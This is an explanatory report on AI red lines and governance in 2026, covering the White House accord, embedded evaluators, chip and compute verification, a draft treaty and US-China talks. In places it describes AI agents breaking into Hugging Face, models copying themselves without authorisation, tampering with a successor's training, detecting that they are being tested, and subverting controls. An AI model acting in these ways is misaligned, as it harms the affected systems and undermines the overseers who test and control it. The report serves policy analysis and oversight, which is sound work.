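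The US government mostly relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 requesting a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The law firm Skadden advised its clients to consider whether their release schedules should allow time for this access, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). CAISI, the American testing centre, also examines models before release under agreements with their developers. Those agreements date from the Biden years and officials have since renegotiated them, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

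### When to test

A month is long enough for automated tests of hacking or biology knowledge, but probably too short for a trial that measures what novices can do in a laboratory. Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London-based evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Before those tests, a misaligned model might also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it makes its money from evaluations, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

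Unlike with self-replication, most of the danger from weapons help comes from what the public does with a model, so a test shortly before release is usually early enough.

In Venice, the IDAIS signatories wanted testing to continue after release. They suggested constant automated checks on how models behave, a central database of incidents, and software that shuts a model down if it operates outside the conditions its developer assumed. None of these measures would work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

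Under China's standards, developers may commission outside safety assessments, and outside bodies and security researchers are expected to test and audit open models, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. But China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic had. Open weights partly make up for the lack of monitors, but the weights of Kimi K3 don't show how much of Moonshot's research is now done by AI agents.

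### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is just the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed. The monitoring has to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended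 ways. Replication isn't among the reported terms, but a model that copied itself to another machine without permission would normally have to hack or access a system in an unintended way first.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

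An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing. The company also picks the auditor, as is normal in accounting, but accounting standards are set by law and auditors who ignore them can face legal penalties. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

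### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

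The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR such access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose expertise in biosecurity makes it a better choice than METR for questions about weapons.

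Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than those METR accepted for an earlier review. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it redacted nothing.

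The redactions in the next report were much more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, which anyone enforcing a red line on self-improvement would need to know. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and perhaps even a safety reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

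An American reader who knows METR's record may be willing to trust it, but a Chinese official has little reason to. Americans would likewise have little reason to trust a Beijing institute that vouched for DeepSeek.

Some Americans are doubtful too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many friends at the companies it examines, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. The criticism about authority matters most for enforcement. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no government backing and can only publish what it finds. That may be enough to embarrass a company that breaks a promise, but only as long as the company keeps letting evaluators in.

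OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training and internal use as well as tests, and have the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

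Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

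### Who decides whether a model is safe

Under the scientists' proposals, the developer would have to prove that a model won't cross a red line, rather than a regulator having to prove that the model is dangerous. The developer would do this through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In Venice the scientists called this proof a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The version of the statement that IDAIS published requires "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". The version in Noema is looser and requires the developer to show transparently that the probability of harm is low. For the most capable models, governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

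Testing alone can hardly show that a model meets such a standard. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model would copy itself without permission in fewer than one task in 10,000. The developer would have to run about 30,000 test tasks without a violation, and even that would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested. A popular agent may carry out millions of tasks a day, so a rate of one in 10,000 would still allow hundreds of violations daily.

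The OECD-hosted post *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models well enough and because a better understanding would probably reveal that the models do cross it. The post compares AI with nuclear power, where operators have to demonstrate extremely low failure rates before they switch a reactor on, whether or not they yet know how to build one that reliable. AI developers who can't do the same would have to redesign their systems.

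The comparison is fair as a moral argument, since nobody should have to accept a serious risk of catastrophe because a company finds safety hard to prove. But engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, and a language model has no parts with known failure rates. If governments applied this burden of proof literally, they would probably have to halt frontier AI development, which some supporters of red lines would welcome. No government has accepted it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company judges first and the AI Office supervises. In China the CAC judges, though mostly on political content. Under the White House accord, the hired auditor and the company's own board judge.

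### Who can stop a developer

As their main penalty, the Beijing signatories proposed that a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. In Venice they added preparations for emergencies, such as contingency plans and tripwires (events that set off a response agreed in advance). They also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like that of doctors and lawyers. An international body would at first only coordinate the national safety authorities and make sure they had basic measures in place. Over time it could set standards for verification and help enforce them. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 again asked for a coordinating body.

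The Global Call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it doesn't specify the mechanisms. The OECD-hosted post describes the aim as an "international political agreement", which need not be legally binding. The post proposes combining treaties with norms, declarations and deals between pairs of countries. It argues that developers must show their systems are safe before deploying them, because fines and prison may deter some misuse but can't deter an irreversible loss of human control.

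| Step | IDAIS proposals | China's current rules | White House accord | EU law and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out about the model | Register large models and training runs | Filing before a public launch | No register | Notification above a computing threshold |
| Test it | Developer, with independent audits | Developer, who may hire outside assessors | Internal team and outside auditor | Developer, normally with outside evaluators |
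| Judge the result | Independent experts, for the most capable models | The CAC, mostly on content | Auditor and board committee | Developer, then the AI Office |
| Stop or punish | Loss of market access | Refuse to register a service or order it offline | Nothing specified | Fines, restriction or recall |

### What rival governments could check

Everything so far concerns a government and its own companies. If China and the United States agreed on red lines, each would also want to know whether the other was cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how each country could check. Both worked at MIRI, which favours strict international limits on AI, but they openly acknowledge what doesn't work yet. They assumed the hardest case, in which a well-funded state tries to deceive the inspectors.

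The first target would be the specialised chips that run AI. Only a few companies make them and large AI projects need thousands, so they are easier to track than secret data centres. Inspectors could start right away by visiting data centres, counting the chips and putting up cameras to check that none leave. A more advanced option is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

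The next problem is finding out what the chips are doing. One method resembles a financial audit. The data centre keeps a record of its work, inspectors check parts of the record, and the operator then must show that the unexplained chip time would be too little for a forbidden training run.

This leaves little room for error if the forbidden run is 10^24 operations. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage. The run would take about 278,000 chip-hours, and the data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator would have to account for more than 96% of those chip-hours. If a cheat could spread the run over a year, the figure would rise to 99.7%. A limit of 10^26 operations, the level in California's law, would be far easier to check, because the run would occupy the entire data centre for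 almost four months.

Inspectors could check the recorded work by repeating some of it, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more optimistic about restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, enough to send answers to users but not to join a large training run elsewhere. They also describe a secure processor, attached to each chip, that could compare the contents of the chip's memory with what the operator declared. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

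A country might hand over a harmless model for testing and use a different one. Some chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved, and can confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. Neither side would see the other's secrets. However, a determined government may be able to defeat the protections on current chips, and the test itself could still miss dangerous capabilities.

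Most of these methods would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because governments can make up for much of the missing technology, such as specialized chips, by giving more inspectors physical access.

### Why the three dangers need different checks

Chip monitoring is best suited to self-improvement that requires large training runs, because an AI system that builds a much more capable successor will normally need a lot of chips for a long time. But it would miss the small experiments that lead to a better training method. Interviews and whistleblowers are more promising for detecting those. Scher and Thiergart rate both methods highly because the methods have worked before and can reveal almost anything people know. They will reveal less as AI agents do more of the research,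 since fewer people will know what is happening.

The ability to self-replicate, by contrast, is fairly easy to test, particularly in open-weight models, but the act is hard to detect. A copy needs only enough computing power to run the model, and a personal computer can run a small one, so counting chips in data centres would not help. Closely monitoring the data centre that holds the weights would help more, but only with closed models.

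AI help with weapons leaves almost no physical trace in the data centre, because chips look the same whether they are used to answer questions about nerve agents or about cooking. Checking for it therefore depends on model tests and trials with people, which raise the same dispute over secrecy as replication tests. The sealed environment could help by keeping the test questions secret as well as the model weights.

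The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, whose inspectors visit industrial plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. This is mainly because small amounts of a pathogen are easy to hide and the equipment used to make biological weapons can also make vaccines. AI help with biological weapons will probably be at least as hard to police.

### A draft treaty

The most complete attempt to turn these methods into law is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI. The draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips,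 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would take about a week to reach the level that needs approval and two years to reach the forbidden one, so a single hidden group is not much of a threat. A hundred such groups working together could reach the forbidden level in a week if communication between them caused no delay, which is why progress in distributed training worries the people who design these checks.

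Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as their draft would allow, and training OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B took about five times as many. The draft would also restrict research on better AI methods, and checks would include interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and a ban on chip exports, and members would "disrupt" a dangerous project elsewhere if necessary.

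The draft treaty addresses self-improvement much better than the other dangers. Halting research and larger training runs would stop models from becoming more capable, which would also limit future replicators and weapons advice. But people could go on using current AI, including open-weight models that can already copy themselves. The drafters acknowledge other drawbacks. The US would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, the world would lose some benefits of better AI, and the monitoring itself might help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could well cause human extinction, and a reader who considers that very unlikely will find it absurd to accept them. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

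### Inspections against sovereignty

Foreign inspectors in a data centre might see military work, trade secrets or personal data, and neither China nor the US has offered to let them in. China's diplomats often invoke sovereignty, but the US has also been reluctant to accept foreign inspections. When Congress put the chemical weapons convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Still, neither country rejects all foreign inspections, since both allow them at their chemical plants.

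Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how countries might leave or relax an agreement on AI. The paper argues that the conditions for relaxing an agreement should give sovereignty priority over easy verification. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and those that feel trapped are more likely to cheat. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A country could also withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

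An exit clause fits a limit on computing power better than it fits a red line. If a country may lawfully build self-replicating AI four months after giving notice, the prohibition no longer holds "under any circumstances". The biological and chemical weapons conventions have the same weakness, since countries can leave with about three months' notice, but few people conclude that the conventions are worthless. A government that leaves one warns other countries that it may be about to do what the convention bans.

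Finke assumes that members couldn't switch off each other's AI and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers have suggested a stronger arrangement in which countries jointly hold the keys to each other's AI chips, so that any country could halt the others' AI. This would enforce an agreement very effectively, but neither military seems at all likely to accept it.

### Market exclusion against trade

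In both Beijing and Venice, Chinese scientists signed the proposal to shut countries out of the market. Their government seems much less likely to agree, since it already objects to American technology controls. In American verification research, by contrast, Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, and the draft treaty would use them against countries that didn't join. A Chinese negotiator could see that as current American policy with a new justification. The state newspaper Global Times has already called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI down a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times.

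Market exclusion is a more natural tool for the EU, which has many customers and few frontier developers. The Commission can already keep a dangerous model off the EU market, whether it is Chinese or American. American developers could lose as much from exclusion as Chinese ones. Exclusion would have little effect on an open-weight model, because the people most likely to misuse it don't need to buy it.

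China has a more attractive offer for countries that mainly want access to AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai, and by September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI group. Beijing has presented the organisation as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, not to carry out inspections. It also wants the UN to be the main forum for global rules, which gives smaller countries a say. But the UN has no AI inspectors, and so far neither proposal includes a way to detect whether China or anyone else is breaking its promises.

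### Binding rules against voluntary ones

Western governments disagree about whether the rules should be binding. The EU and some American states have passed laws, but the White House (2026) has proposed a policy framework that would override the state laws without creating a new regulator. Chinese officials readily issue binding rules at home, but not on replication or weapons. The Chinese and American scientists who signed the IDAIS statements are closer to the EU's position than to that of either of their governments.

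The one real advantage of voluntary promises is speed. Anthropic had evaluators at work about a month after Amodei proposed it, whereas a treaty would take years, and officials can learn from the companies' experience before they write a law. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into regulation. Until then, a company that missed the 31 December deadline would break its word to the president but not federal law. The planned American and Chinese alert system for AI incidents could also start without a treaty, though it would only alert each side after something had gone wrong.

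## What have governments agreed across the divide?

China and Western governments have not agreed on any red line against AI replication, self-improvement or help with weapons. The closest they have come is a 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement limits what a government may do with AI, but it does not cover a model copying itself or teaching someone to grow a pathogen. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

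### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments didn't mention models copying themselves or helping terrorists make viruses, though the first would presumably be an issue of control and the second would be misuse. They didn't forbid anything, but promised to study the risks together and write their own policies, which they expected to differ.

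Ministers in Seoul mentioned autonomous replication in a statement six months later, but China did not sign it. Later summits focused less on the subject. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain rejected, and the British government complained that it did too little about national security. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

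Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this American wording. The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same commitment.

This is a real limit on the use of AI, and both governments have publicly accepted it. They gave up fairly little by doing so, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. AI can still influence a launch decision, for example by analysing the warning data that a president sees. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

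### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The main result on AI was an agreement to start talks. A centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure what the new channels would achieve.

In September, shortly before Xi's return visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi held talks on 24 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

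Within hours, however, both governments published lists of outcomes that included AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a "communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet has almost the same wording. Kelly and colleagues were still right in one sense, because two matching lists are not a signed agreement on AI. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps that helped rivals understand each other better.

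The two lists use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot under Washington's current usage.

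China's own account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and said that both leaders had agreed to prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), but the ministry's own list of eight outcomes does not include that promise. The promise would be the closest the two governments have come to a joint position on weapons help, though neither Xi nor Wang specified what kind of misuse they meant.

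### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Both quotations are from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

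The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Neither report mentions the new dialogue or the incident channel, although Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

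Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, which only American officials have reported, it is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. There is reason to be careful with such reports. After the May meeting, the White House claimed agreement on denying Iran a nuclear weapon and on denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, as Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) noted. China's silence isn't necessarily a denial, though, because its list of outcomes in September did include a milder version of the point about Iran.

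Even if Xi agreed to the full wording, a requirement that humans be involved in military decisions would not cover a civilian model that copied itself or helped a terrorist. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. Delegates discussed four themes: the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Self-replication and help with weapons could have come up under the last two, but governments did not negotiate a red line on either. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the meeting, which does not commit anyone else to its contents.

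A new scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva. Yoshua Bengio, one of its co-chairs, had signed the scientists' red lines, but the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the trust of both Beijing and Washington, but it leaves others to propose red lines.

Brookings later gathered officials and experts to discuss the summer's meetings. Some were encouraged that the panel's work had extended the UN's interest beyond access to AI and into safety. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it has little time to become more specific.

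| Text or meeting | Closest it comes to replication or self-improvement | Closest it comes to weapons help | Do both sides' accounts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Names problems of control as a risk | Names misuse and biotechnology as concerns | Yes, one shared text |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | Human control of nuclear launch decisions only | No limit on helping people make weapons | Yes |
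| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI safety | Talks on AI safety | On starting talks |
| UN dialogue, July 2026 | A theme on human oversight | A theme on safe AI | No negotiated text |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Preventing "misuse and abuse", in Chinese accounts | On the dialogue and channel |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | General human control, in Xinhua's account | No reported limit on helping people make weapons | Not on military decisions |

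### What if an AI system acts without orders?

Security experts from the two countries, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published more specific recommendations in September 2026, drawing on a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They worry that one country's AI system might attack the other's computers without anyone ordering it to, leaving the victim minutes to decide whether the attack was an act of war.

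Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy. The Shenzhen understanding has the same ambiguity, so a shared definition would be a useful addition to it.

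Neither expert proposed a red line on self-replication, but Jiang's other idea, a military hotline for AI incidents, could help if a model did replicate itself. If a model spread from a Chinese laboratory onto American hospital computers, for example, Chinese officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had authorised this, and perhaps how to stop it. They could do so only if the laboratory had told them about the incident.

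The existing military hotline sets a discouraging precedent. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, according to AsiaOne. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. That delay might be tolerable for a model that spreads slowly from machine to machine, but not for two automated systems attacking each other. The two militaries did agree at the September summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

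### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI.

The compact is still only a plan, with no text, but the G20 is a sensible place to pursue it because China, the United States and the EU are all members. Human oversight could include a rule against unauthorised copying, and independent checks would go beyond anything Trump and Xi have agreed. But help with weapons isn't one of the compact's four headings, and the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could remove anything it disliked.

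### Why have governments not gone further?

Each side suspects that the other's interest in safety is really about winning. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, a rule that slowed American companies would make the country less safe.

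The United States is also reluctant to impose rules at home. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval before release, so his administration is unlikely to accept licensing by an international body.

Chinese state media and other commentators have similarly claimed that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Global Times expressed the same suspicion when it called Anthropic's appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War" tactic. The suspicion has some logic, because an agreement that froze both countries' computing power at today's levels would preserve a five-to-one American advantage. By the UN panel's count, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

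Export controls make this worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Xi said in Washington that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". American officials can reply that they have no reason to sell chips to a military rival. But while the controls are expanding, Chinese negotiators will find it hard to believe that a limit on training is only about safety.

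Accusations of copying are another obstacle. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The dispute matters for red lines because shared testing would require each side to let the other's experts question its models at length. An American company that believes Moonshot is copying its models would worry that Chinese testers might use the answers for more than testing.

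The two governments are also building separate coalitions. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Brookings reports, while the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June that favours economic growth through AI. Neither initiative rules out a joint red line, but each gives its sponsor an easier alternative to negotiating with the other.

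### Have governments met the Global Call's deadline?

As of 5 December, governments have not reached the agreement on red lines that the Global Call urges them to reach by the end of 2026. The Shenzhen understanding is the most recent candidate, but it involves two countries, covers only military decisions and has no published text.

Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main unresolved issue reported so far for that meeting. The next UN dialogue and the British compact are both due in 2027, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.
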